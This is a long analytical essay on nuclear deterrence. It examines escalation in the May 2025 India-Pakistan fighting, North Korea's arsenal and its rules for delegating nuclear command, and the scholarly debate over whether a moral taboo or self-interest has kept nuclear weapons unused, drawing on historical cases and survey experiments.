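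Some Indian strikes landed near nuclear sites. The Nur Khan base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons, although the division's offices are more than a kilometer away. A rumor spread that India had also hit the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, an alleged nuclear storage site. India's air force denied it, and Clary found very little evidence for it that May. But nine months later, Ladwig reported that satellite images confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha bases. Sargodha is reputed to hold some of Pakistan's warheads. Ladwig found no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, and India has not commented on these strikes.

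Pakistani officers could not have known India's intentions at the time. A counterforce campaign might also begin with attacks on air defenses, runways and tunnel entrances. Indian media reported that intercepted messages showed Pakistani fears that India would attack Pakistan's command system next, although Indian officials had an interest in spreading that story. The Pakistani analyst Arif adds in *Escalation and Restraint* that India's BrahMos cruise missile could carry a nuclear warhead, so Pakistan might mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

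American mediation worked much as it had in earlier crises, but with a different motive. Washington no longer needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and at first stayed out, so fear of escalation probably drew it in. Rubio offered Munir help in starting talks with India and passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop. India still insists that nobody mediated. Clary thinks another country could conceivably have played this role, but none that tried was as effective.

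### Which limits were crossed, and which held

The 2025 fighting went further than the 2019 clash, when India bombed one site and Pakistan replied once. In 2025 India hit nine sites on the first night and was attacking air bases by the fourth. It had not attacked Pakistani military bases in 2016 or 2019. For the first time, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India. The two countries also used armed drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before, and India struck deeper into Punjab than it had since 1971.

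Other limits held. Neither army tried to seize territory, even in Kashmir. The navies maneuvered but did not fight. No piloted aircraft is known to have crossed the border, though both air forces sent planes across in 2019. Fear of air defenses probably explains the lack of crossings better than restraint does, since long-range missiles and drones let both sides strike deeper without risking a captured pilot.

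### Did deterrence hold?

The best evidence that deterrence worked is that both governments stopped well short of full-scale war. Clary points out that by the morning of May 10, each could have claimed it was its turn to strike. India seemed to have the upper hand and still accepted a ceasefire. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries, concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, although Indians and Pakistanis disagreed about how little. She thinks this confidence also made both sides more willing to take risks with conventional weapons.

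Pessimists worry more about the trend, because India has used more force in each crisis since 2016. On May 12 Modi said India had only paused its operation, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail," and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Sood reads this as a warning that India might not limit its next strikes to terrorist targets.

Three crises without nuclear use cannot show whether the danger is growing. If the risk of nuclear use was 2 percent in 2016 and doubled with each crisis, to 4 percent in 2019 and 8 percent in 2025, the chance that all three would end without nuclear use was 87 percent. If the risk stayed at 2 percent, the chance was 94 percent. The outcomes so far are almost equally likely in both cases, but the next crisis would carry a 16 percent risk if the risk is doubling and a 2 percent risk if it is constant.

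Modi's government says that India has established a "new normal" in which it can punish Pakistan with conventional force despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Ladwig calls the method "bounded punishment," meaning several days of precise strikes that hurt the other side's military without trying to defeat it. He does not claim that it will prevent future terrorist attacks, and he leaves open whether India could repeat it. India showed that it could attack a nuclear-armed neighbor's air bases without provoking a nuclear response. But one of Pakistan's stated conditions for nuclear use is the loss of a large part of its army or air force, and there is no clear evidence that India destroyed any aircraft on the ground. The fighting is therefore weak evidence of how Pakistan would respond to a campaign that crippled its air force.

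Pakistan's government rejects the idea of a new normal. Arif argues that Pakistan's conventional response restored deterrence, and credits it with hitting 26 Indian sites, including batteries of the Russian-made S-400 air defense system. The evidence supports only part of this argument. Pakistan did succeed against Indian aircraft on May 7, without making any nuclear threat. But its later drones and missiles did hardly any visible damage, and it was Pakistan's operations chief who kept phoning on May 10. Pakistan has less need to threaten nuclear war if it can defend itself with conventional weapons, but nuclear threats may look more useful if its missiles fail again in a longer war.

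Each government still tells its public that it won. General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, repeated the official account in a lecture on August 25, 2026. Sushant Singh, in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor*, argued that the gaps in Chauhan's account expose the risk of nuclear escalation. A government that believes its own account of an easy victory may take greater risks in the next conflict.

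### What has changed since, and how fast the next crisis could move

Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force in August 2025 to operate conventional missiles. According to Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026), the aim is to make India less sure that it can control an escalating conflict, without trying to match India's forces. Pakistan has also put its conventional and nuclear forces more firmly under Munir and signed new defense agreements. Chauhan warned that these agreements might make Pakistan overconfident (Rana, *Pak pacts may fuel 'overconfidence'*, 2026).

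India is preparing for deeper strikes that it hopes would stay below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. Dawn says the fighting strengthened the case for long-delayed theater commands, which would put army, navy and air force units under one commander. Arif notes that India has also signed a deal with France for 114 Rafale fighters. *Pakistan's military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) judged that India still had the military advantage but would have to keep modernizing to maintain it.

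Communication between the two governments remains weak. Before the fighting, Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser, which could have revived a channel to his Indian counterpart, but Pakistan's military said the two never spoke directly. Modi has since ruled out talks while terrorism continues. In October 2025, a South Asian Voices commentary still listed restoring military-to-military communication among the steps the two countries needed to take. The two militaries' operations chiefs have a hotline, but on May 10 Pakistan's chief took four hours to reach his counterpart.

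The ceasefire has mostly held. On the night of July 17, 2026, Indian troops fired at suspicious movement near the Line of Control in Rajouri district and the other side fired back, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir*. Kunitsyna (2026), writing for the Russian news site Vesti, reported that NDTV described this as the first major breach since May 2025. Daily Pioneer's *Army fires around two dozen rounds after suspicious movement near LoC* (2026) describes a smaller incident in Poonch district on November 16.

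The governments' language is harsher than these incidents. In October, Pakistan warned of a forceful response to any attack, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026). In November, Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that India was creating conditions for another conflict.

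India has not retaliated automatically, although Modi's speech implied it would. A car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort killed more than a dozen people in November 2025, and investigators linked the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammed, but India did not strike Pakistan. This is some evidence that India's losses in the May fighting made it more cautious, at least for a while, as Clary expected.

If India decides to strike, it may wait about as long as it has before, which was ten days in 2016, twelve in 2019 and fifteen in 2025. The fighting would probably escalate faster, though. India lost aircraft in 2025 because it left Pakistan's air defenses alone, so it has a strong military reason to attack them first next time, along with the new rocket launchers. Pakistan would then have a reason to fire its rockets before losing them. Dawn expects the side that strikes first to gain a decisive advantage. It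 also notes that many critical Pakistani sites are close to the border, so conventional strikes could reach facilities connected to Pakistan's nuclear deterrent early in a war.

In 2025, about three days passed between the first Indian strikes and the attack on Nur Khan, which gave the US government time to change its mind. The ceasefire still took effect more than nineteen hours after Vance called Modi, and the heaviest strikes of the conflict came during those hours. If the next conflict opens with attacks on air defenses and air bases, the most dangerous exchanges could be over before any mediator reaches both sides.

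## Does deterrence work with North Korea?

North Korea is the hardest case for proliferation optimists. Its arsenal is small, one man decides whether to use it, and its much stronger enemies have plans to destroy the weapons and kill him. If fear of retaliation restrains Kim Jong Un under these conditions, it would probably restrain most other rulers.

### How many warheads, and how many missiles

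Recent estimates of North Korea's arsenal range from about 50 warheads to 150. SIPRI estimated 60 as of January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites outside experts who think the country has assembled about 50 and has material for up to 90. President Trump gave a figure of 57 in August, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington research group. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), published on 38 North, a website specializing in North Korea, gives 60 to 100. Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul gave the highest estimate, 127 to 150, according to Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025).

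Part of the gap arises because some analysts count assembled warheads and others count the bombs North Korea could make from its material. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about uranium. North Korea makes its plutonium at Yongbyon, where satellites can watch the reactor, but Lee attributes only 15 to 19 warheads to plutonium. He thinks 115 to 131 contain enriched uranium, which centrifuges can produce inside ordinary-looking buildings. Outsiders have to guess how many centrifuges there are, how well they run, and whether some plants remain undiscovered.

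It is hard to estimate how many bombs North Korea could make, even at a plant that Kim has shown on camera. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites expert estimates that the plant he visited in June 2026 has some 4,600 centrifuges and could make 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. That is enough for four to eight bombs a year by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms per weapon. If North Korea had made 2,000 kilograms in all, it could build 80 bombs at 25 kilograms each, or 133 with a more efficient design that needed only 15.

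North Korea's ability to deter the United States depends more on how many of its missiles can reach the country than on the total size of its arsenal. According to the Congressional Research Service, American military intelligence estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer such missiles and could have 50 by 2035. A surprise attack might destroy a force of ten, but North Korea could still strike Seoul and Tokyo with its many shorter-range missiles.

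### How plans to kill the ruler encourage early launch

North Korea would probably lose a long conventional war against South Korea and the United States. Like Pakistan, it threatens to use nuclear weapons early so that its enemies will not start one. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies partly on plans for precision strikes against the North's missile launchers and leaders. It has advertised this since 2016. The two sides' plans can make each other more dangerous:

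1. If only Kim can order a launch, killing him looks like a way to disable dozens of weapons by hitting one target.
2. Kim knows this, and knows that if he waits for proof of an attack he may die before he can respond. He can plan to fire at the first signs of one, authorize others to fire if he dies, or order crews to launch automatically if they lose contact with headquarters.
3. These arrangements make a surprise attack less attractive, because killing Kim would no longer save Seoul. They also make a mistaken launch more likely. During a crisis, a conventional strike that happened to cut his communications could look like an attempt to kill him.
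4. Allied commanders who think that North Korean crews may fire at any moment have more reason to strike first, and to hit the launchers and headquarters together.
5. Their preparations would be partly visible to Kim, who would conclude that he had even less time.

Arceneaux and Feaver cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein took a similar precaution by authorizing his officers in advance to use chemical weapons if an attack decapitated his regime. The American-led coalition stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, so it is unknown whether the officers would have obeyed.

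The pressure to fire first is weaker than this spiral suggests, at least for a ruler who wants to live. Suppose Kim would certainly die in an allied first strike but would have a 10 percent chance of surviving the war if he fired first. If he waits, he survives unless the strike comes, so firing first improves his odds only if he is more than 90 percent sure that it is coming. If his bunker also gave him a 10 percent chance of surviving the strike, firing first would never improve his odds.

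This reasoning fails if Kim is already losing a war. A ruler who expects defeat to kill him may gladly accept a 10 percent chance of survival. The reasoning also barely applies to a launch after his death, when retaliation can no longer hurt him. The prospect of such a launch might deter the attack that would kill him, but even in peacetime he would need officers who can fire nuclear weapons without him.

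### The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution

A 2013 law allowed North Korea to use nuclear weapons only on the "final order" of the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un. A new law in September 2022 kept his sole authority but added an exception. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a preset plan. The law also permits nuclear use when North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership, even a non-nuclear one, is imminent. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reported that Ankit Panda, an expert on the country's arsenal, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorize strikes if Kim were killed.

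In May 2026 the South Korean government released what it said was North Korea's revised constitution. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, another of Kim's posts. The new element is an explicit statement that he may delegate authority to use them to a "state nuclear command organization." The automatic-launch rule was already in the 2022 law, although DW's *North Korea quietly ramps up its nuclear program* (2026) dates it to May 2026.

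Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the constitutional article on delegating nuclear command as a move toward a decentralized system. North Korea is spreading its weapons among mobile launchers, which may lose contact with the capital when they scatter to remote areas. If only Kim could authorize their use, launchers that lost contact could not retaliate. The institute says it is unclear whether he would delegate in practice. According to 38 North's briefing, the article almost certainly changed nothing, because a leader who commands the weapons could always delegate. On this view, the text is meant to present North Korea as a responsible nuclear power and to warn its enemies that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

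The wording fits 38 North's reading better. It permits delegation without requiring it, and the recipient is a central body, which sounds more like a plan for succession than permission for missile crews to fire. But the institute's practical point holds whatever the constitution says. Arceneaux and Feaver had already judged in 2022 that control probably loosens early in a crisis, and they found no evidence that North Korea's weapons have coded locks. Once Kim releases the warheads, crews may face no physical barrier to firing them.

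If North Korea is bluffing about automatic launch, the threat adds no risk that it will launch by mistake. But the allies can't be sure it is bluffing, so the threat may still deter them from attacking in peacetime and frighten them into attacking in a crisis.

### Are dictators harder to deter?

North Korea is a personalist dictatorship, a regime in which no party, army or court can check the ruler's decisions. In *Armed and Dangerous*, Sagan (2018) counts only one earlier ruler with both nuclear weapons and this kind of power, Stalin from 1949 to 1953. He expects personalist dictators to miscalculate because they surround themselves with relatives and flatterers. Saddam Hussein, for example, invaded Kuwait in 1990 after consulting only his son-in-law. He also forbade his intelligence agencies to report on the United States, which he considered his own specialty.

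Sagan's most worrying example is the false alarm of January 2018, when Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming missile. American satellites and radars showed nothing, and officers quickly reported the error. North Korea relies on old Soviet radar technology and has no such satellites to check it against. An officer there who admitted a mistake might be executed, and Kim, having heard Trump's threats, might find a similar false warning believable.

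Rose McDermott, a political scientist who studies the psychology of leaders, argues more broadly in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that personalist rulers hear little bad news, have nobody to restrain their paranoia or vanity, and care little about harm to ordinary citizens. They may take great risks for status, and if they feel humiliated they may want revenge even when it is against their interests. They also learn poorly, because their advisers are afraid to mention failures.

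Much of her evidence comes from psychological experiments on ordinary people and from Saddam, who never had a nuclear weapon. She acknowledges that neither Mao nor the Kims have used one but replies that "the absence of evidence" is not "evidence of absence." That reply is fair for rare events, but the twenty years without nuclear use since North Korea's first test are evidence against a risk as high as 10 percent a year, but barely any against a risk of 2 percent.

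Optimists reply that selfishness makes such rulers easier to deter from suicidal attacks. Kim has killed relatives and rivals to stay in power, and a nuclear attack on the United States or South Korea would probably end his rule and his life. Saddam had chemical weapons in 1991 and did not use them against the coalition. In a recording, he said that people would have called him stupid for using them when his regime's existence was not at stake. McDermott takes this as a sign that he cared mostly about his reputation, but deterrence theory would also predict it.

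Sagan accepts much of this reply. In August 2017, Trump's national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, doubted that classical deterrence applied to a regime as brutal as North Korea's. Sagan answered that deterrence could work if Washington threatened to strike Kim and his forces rather than his subjects, and only in response to aggression. He also proposed promising North Korean officers that they would escape punishment if they refused to launch.

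Kim cannot easily tell a threat to kill him in retaliation from a plan to kill him first, because both require the same missiles and the same knowledge of where he is. The offer to his officers might prevent a launch, but it would also give him a reason to trust automatic procedures more than people. Threatening the ruler therefore probably strengthens deterrence in ordinary times but makes a crisis more dangerous.

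### 2010, 2017 and the years since

North Korea's deadliest attacks since it became a nuclear state came in 2010, under Kim's father, Kim Jong Il. In March a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In November North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed two marines and two civilians. South Korea returned fire. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, later wrote that Washington had talked Seoul out of a larger response involving aircraft.

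Nuclear weapons may have had little to do with these attacks, even though the attacks seem to fit the stability–instability paradox. North Korea had tested only two devices by then, and its artillery had been able to hit Seoul for decades. The North had also done worse before it had nuclear weapons. In 1983 its agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon, killing 17 of its members and four Burmese, and in 1987 they destroyed an airliner with 115 people aboard. The attacks of 2010 show that a personalist ruler would kill South Koreans when he expected a limited reply, but not that he was indifferent to a large one.

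The crisis of 2017 was a better test of McDermott's theory because it involved threats and insults aimed at Kim personally. In July North Korea tested its first missiles able to reach the United States. In August Trump promised "fire and fury," and North Korea announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. Kim postponed the launch within days. In September North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb. Trump mocked Kim at the United Nations as "Rocket Man" and threatened to destroy his country. Kim's foreign minister suggested that North Korea might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific. That month, American military families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders, which Kim could have mistaken for the last step before an attack.

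Kim answered the humiliation with a rude statement and another missile test. Nobody died, and he did not fire missiles toward Guam or set off the explosion in the Pacific. In January 2018 he said his arsenal was perfected, and he soon opened talks. This is fairly good evidence that he could control his response to an insult. It is weaker evidence that deterrence caused the calm, because he may have stopped testing once he had what he wanted. We also do not know how close he came to believing that an attack was imminent.

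Since talks with Trump collapsed in 2019, North Korea has tested dozens of missiles and rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korean bases and ports. It has also sent troops to support Russia, about 25,000 in rotation by a Ukrainian intelligence estimate. But it has not tested a nuclear device since 2017, and it is laying mines and building fences along the border, which suggests that it expects to defend that line. 38 North's article on doctrine warns that North Korea could use a larger arsenal to shield raids or clashes at sea, as many Indians believe Pakistan has done. So far, North Korea has not attacked the South on the scale of 2010, even as its arsenal has grown. American intelligence concluded in 2026 that North Korea "is likely to remain deterred," DW reports.

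Optimists can cite that record, but it doesn't include the cases that worry pessimists most. Since its first nuclear test, North Korea has not faced defeat in a war, and as far as outsiders know, neither Kim nor his father has received a convincing warning that an enemy was about to kill him.

### What Pyongyang may have learned from Iran

DW expects the attacks on Iran to give North Korea little reason to change course. This is probably right, but the war can't have caused the build-up, because Kim called for an "exponential" increase in his arsenal in December 2022, well before the first strikes on Iran. In August 2026, Trump openly contrasted the two countries, saying that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, while Kim would be "fine as long as we have a smart president," according to the Institute for the Study of War.

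The war may have had more effect on how Kim prepares to fight. In the first hours of its June 2025 attack, Israel killed the heads of Iran's armed forces and Revolutionary Guards, the kind of strike the 2022 law was meant to deter. The wars in Iran and Ukraine also showed how quickly armies use up missiles. In June 2026 Kim ordered that North Korea's missile production capacity grow two and a half times in five years, and according to 38 North's briefing, most of the new missiles will probably carry conventional warheads. If so, he would have more ways to fight before using nuclear weapons. But most of this is inference, since his government usually justifies its weapons by pointing to American and South Korean threats.

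Washington has tried to reduce those threats. In August Trump ordered cuts to a joint exercise with South Korea, and North Korea called the gesture "meaningless." In November Kim ignored Trump's offer to meet during a visit to Asia. Days later Kim toured nuclear facilities and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Kim has said that relations can improve if the United States accepts North Korea's nuclear status. Some conservative politicians in Seoul fear that Trump will accept it, and they want South Korea to build its own bomb. President Lee Jae Myung has called that idea "unrealistic and irresponsible."

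On the same tour, Kim called for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un vows expansion of North Korea's nuclear weapons deployment* (2026). South Korean military intelligence already expects new short-range launchers near the border, including some that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. If Kim keeps nuclear warheads with these launchers, he will have to decide whether to let officers near the front fire them early, as Pakistan must with its Nasr missile. South Korean gunners firing at conventional artillery could then unknowingly destroy nuclear weapons, and Kim might think an attack on his arsenal had begun.

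## Is it self-interest or a moral norm that has kept nuclear weapons unused?

Fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the only reason for restraint, because the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat by enemies that had no nuclear weapons. North Vietnam did have nuclear-armed backers, the Soviet Union and China, that might have retaliated. But Britain didn't use its nuclear weapons either when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Argentina had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would have started a nuclear war on its behalf.

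Self-interest might explain why governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. A government may doubt that the weapons would help on the battlefield, fear losing allies, or worry that other states would copy it. The alternative is that leaders, or the people they answer to, think nuclear use is wrong.

### Tannenwald's nuclear taboo

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that a taboo has developed since Hiroshima, a moral norm that makes nuclear use seem illegitimate whatever its military value. She defines the taboo as a belief about nuclear use, separate from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. Otherwise, non-use would be both the thing to explain and the evidence for the explanation. She thinks some state would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War without the taboo, though she doesn't think it explains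 everything.

In her account, the norm can affect a decision through the leader's own conscience, through voters at home or through foreign opinion. The leader has to share the norm only in the first case, so a president who sees nothing wrong with nuclear weapons may still hold back because allies and voters would be appalled.

Her claim is about beliefs, so much of her evidence is what American officials told one another in private. In late 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical reasons not to use the bomb in Korea. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, saw few good targets, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the weapons less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned that the world regarded the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning." When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under consideration, the alarmed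 British prime minister hurried to Washington.

Tannenwald suspects that moral reluctance lay behind some of the practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons in Korea. Officers who opposed nuclear use tended to see no targets there, while those who favored it saw plenty. Hardly any troops had trained for a nuclear battle, partly because Truman had shown little interest in preparing for one. Her suspicion is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, since she can trace almost any practical obstacle back to hidden reluctance.

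Her evidence from 1953 is stronger because it comes from men who wanted to get rid of the taboo and so had no reason to invent it. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed." His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceded at the same meeting that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb." Yet in May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the armistice talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody found out whether the taboo would have stopped Eisenhower.

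By the Vietnam War, some officials seem to have shared the norm. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had counted for very little in the decision not to use nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara said he had privately advised both presidents never to use them first, although official policy threatened first use. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described several unusual nuclear schemes to State Department planners. One device would have exploded over the battlefield but done only conventional damage to the target. Another scheme relied on a nuclear explosion inside the United States. The planners rejected them all because they objected to the explosion itself, whatever its effects, as one would expect if the taboo were real.

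Johnson's advisers also feared a wider war with China, so conscience was not their only motive. Richard Nixon apparently had no moral objection. In 1969 his staff drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. He canceled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly. But the protesters opposed the war itself and would also have condemned a purely conventional Duck Hook, so the case is weaker evidence of a norm against nuclear use than she suggests.

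In the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. When someone asked his chief of staff, John Sununu, about small nuclear weapons, he reportedly replied, "we just don't do things like that." But the United States also had an overwhelming conventional advantage, and Colin Powell, the top military officer, recalled in his memoirs that a study had shown it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to do serious damage to one dispersed Iraqi division. Tannenwald accepts that Washington didn't need the weapons, but replies that officials ask whether they "need" a weapon only if they already see it as a last resort. Her point about how officials thought is fair, but they could also have come to see nuclear weapons as a last resort for practical reasons.

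She also describes how a stigma on one weapon can make others look acceptable. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also wrecked Iraq's power and water systems, which indirectly killed large numbers of civilians.

### A taboo or a tradition?

The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word (*Taboo or tradition*, 2010). A real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He prefers the term "tradition of non-use", which he bases on prudence and reputation rather than morality. The effects of a nuclear attack are so horrible that any state that launched one would lose standing, and leaders who foresee this deter themselves.

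The two theories lead to different predictions when a government has more to gain from a nuclear strike. Suppose striking an enemy that cannot retaliate is worth 10 to a government, which would lose allies and trade worth 30 as a result. Under either theory, it holds back. If the war goes badly and the strike becomes worth 40, the government may use the weapon under Paul's theory, while a full taboo would still stop it. The theories also differ about what would follow a nuclear attack. If the attacker won its war and its partners soon forgave it, other governments would expect to lose less by using nuclear weapons, and the tradition could collapse. A moral conviction might survive the same event, or even grow stronger.

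The American record doesn't settle the question, because no president since 1945 has faced the defeat of the United States itself. Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's self-interest explanation better, while McNamara fits Tannenwald's moral one. The two explanations also overlap. If a leader holds back purely to keep allies who would leave because they think nuclear use is wrong, the leader is acting from self-interest, but only because of the allies' moral beliefs.

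### What people say in surveys

Since 2013, researchers have tested whether ordinary citizens hold to the nuclear taboo by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of an imaginary crisis. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. When conventional and nuclear weapons had the same 90 percent chance of destroying it, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the chance for conventional weapons dropped to 45 percent, just over half did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly afraid that it would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

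Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated Truman's 1945 choice in a survey of Americans. In their scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran that will kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The president can instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians, to shock the government into surrender. About 60 percent of respondents approved of the bombing, according to Zhang (2017), who covered a talk by Sagan for Harvard's student newspaper. A majority still approved in a version where the bomb would kill two million civilians.

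Older polls had suggested that Americans were growing more averse to the use of nuclear weapons. In 1945, 76 percent either supported both atomic bombings of Japan or wanted more, according to figures in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. By 2015 that share was 31 percent. But the Iran study suggests that many people who regret Hiroshima would approve of a similar attack if American soldiers were dying now.

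Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended this work to Britain, France and Israel in a 2022 study. Goddard and Larkin (2025) summarize the pattern in *Nuclear Shibboleths*: people prefer conventional weapons if all else is equal, support nuclear weapons when they work better, and become less supportive as civilian deaths rise. Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, changing only which country carried out the attack. Respondents approved of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner about as readily as one by their own government. They were less willing to accept a nuclear strike by other countries, but the same was true of conventional strikes.

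This finding weakens Paul's argument as well as Tannenwald's. Both assume that a state that used nuclear weapons would lose friends, but Schwartz's respondents would apparently forgive a friendly state for using them. The foreign governments that alarmed Truman's officials might react differently from survey respondents.

Russians have looked more reluctant. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found in a 2023 study that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in an imagined Baltic war with NATO. They also opposed a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which suggests that concern for civilians was not their only reason. But as Schwartz notes, NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation could produce the same answers.

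In a 2025 study of which arguments change Americans' minds about nuclear use, Sagan and Valentino showed respondents arguments for and against it together, as in a real debate. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford center that Sagan co-directs, reports that counterarguments canceled most of the effects. The exception was the warning that American use would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies, which lowered support even after respondents had read the counterargument. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. The American public's reluctance therefore seems to come mostly from long-term self-interest.

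### What surveys can and cannot show about leaders

Tannenwald's defenders answer that the results depend on what respondents are told. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated one of the experiments but added questions about the laws of war. They found that norms against targeting civilians significantly restrained American opinion. In other studies, support fell when respondents read vivid accounts of civilian suffering or heard political leaders argue against a strike. Schwartz accepts these findings but says none of them shows the absolute prohibition that a taboo implies.

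Public support for using nuclear weapons depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said that another nuclear strike on a civilian area should never be legal. If 60 percent of the same public approves of the hypothetical strike on Iran, then at least 43 percent of Americans would approve of an attack they think the law should forbid. People probably state a principle when the question is abstract and relax it when the alternative is 20,000 dead soldiers, which is the kind of choice a wartime president would face.

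Surveys are most useful for testing whether voters would punish a leader. If 60 percent would approve of the bombing, a president has less to fear from public opinion than Nixon believed he did. But Nixon expected outrage and acted on that expectation, and such a belief can restrain a leader even if it is mistaken.

Surveys reveal much less about a leader's own judgment. Respondents to the Iran scenario don't have to give the order, and they are told that the bomb will probably end the war. A real president would have generals who disagreed and no assurance that it would work. But leaders may be no more squeamish than the public. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that use variations of the Iran scenario. It concludes that choices depend heavily on the context and the person, and warns against assuming that leaders will avoid nuclear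 weapons in a deep crisis.

Researchers have looked to the records of Cold War wargames for better evidence about officials. Reid Pauly found that players worried about both retaliation and a reputation for warmongering. This supports Paul more than Tannenwald, though some players may also have had moral objections that they didn't voice for fear of sounding naive among strategists.

### More accurate weapons and the norm

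Goddard and Larkin think the debate lumps together motives that could soon pull in different directions. Their test case is the new generation of accurate nuclear weapons with small explosions. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with a force as low as 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and may land within five meters of its target. The warhead on a Minuteman missile has a force of about 300 kilotons. Lieber and Press estimated in 2009 that a strike on China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill three to four million people, while accurate low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700. (That assumes explosions in the air, which produce less fallout.)

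| Reason for holding back | Likely effect of accurate, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war would be too destructive | Use becomes more likely, because the damage is smaller |
| The enemy's nuclear threats are believable | Use becomes less likely, because a limited reply is easier to believe |
| Any nuclear use is wrong | No change |
| Killing civilians is wrong | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians die |
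| Political argument decides which norm applies | Could go either way |

In the last row, Goddard and Larkin add their own objection that both sides treat a norm as a fixed barrier, strong or weak, when politicians and activists constantly argue over what it means. For example, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which helped bring about a 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, condemns them as indiscriminate. An advocate of accurate nuclear bombs can reply that those bombs are not indiscriminate. An argument meant to strengthen the taboo could therefore make some nuclear weapons seem acceptable.

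They don't predict who will win, and they stress that any nuclear weapon detonated over a city would kill indiscriminately. But their analysis shows why the source of restraint matters. If leaders hold back only because the weapons kill too many civilians, weapons engineered to kill fewer would remove that reason.

### Does the norm bind new nuclear states?

Most of Tannenwald's case studies are American. Other nuclear states have also shown restraint, but their motives are harder to document. Israel came closest to a decision in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked. According to a later account by an Israeli official, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir told him to forget it. She may have found the idea repugnant, worried about the Soviet Union, or judged that the army would recover.

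Pakistan and North Korea rely on threats to use nuclear weapons first, which gives them a reason to weaken the norm against nuclear use. Their threats are less effective if an enemy thinks moral shame would stop them from firing, so both governments gain from presenting early nuclear use as a normal part of defense.

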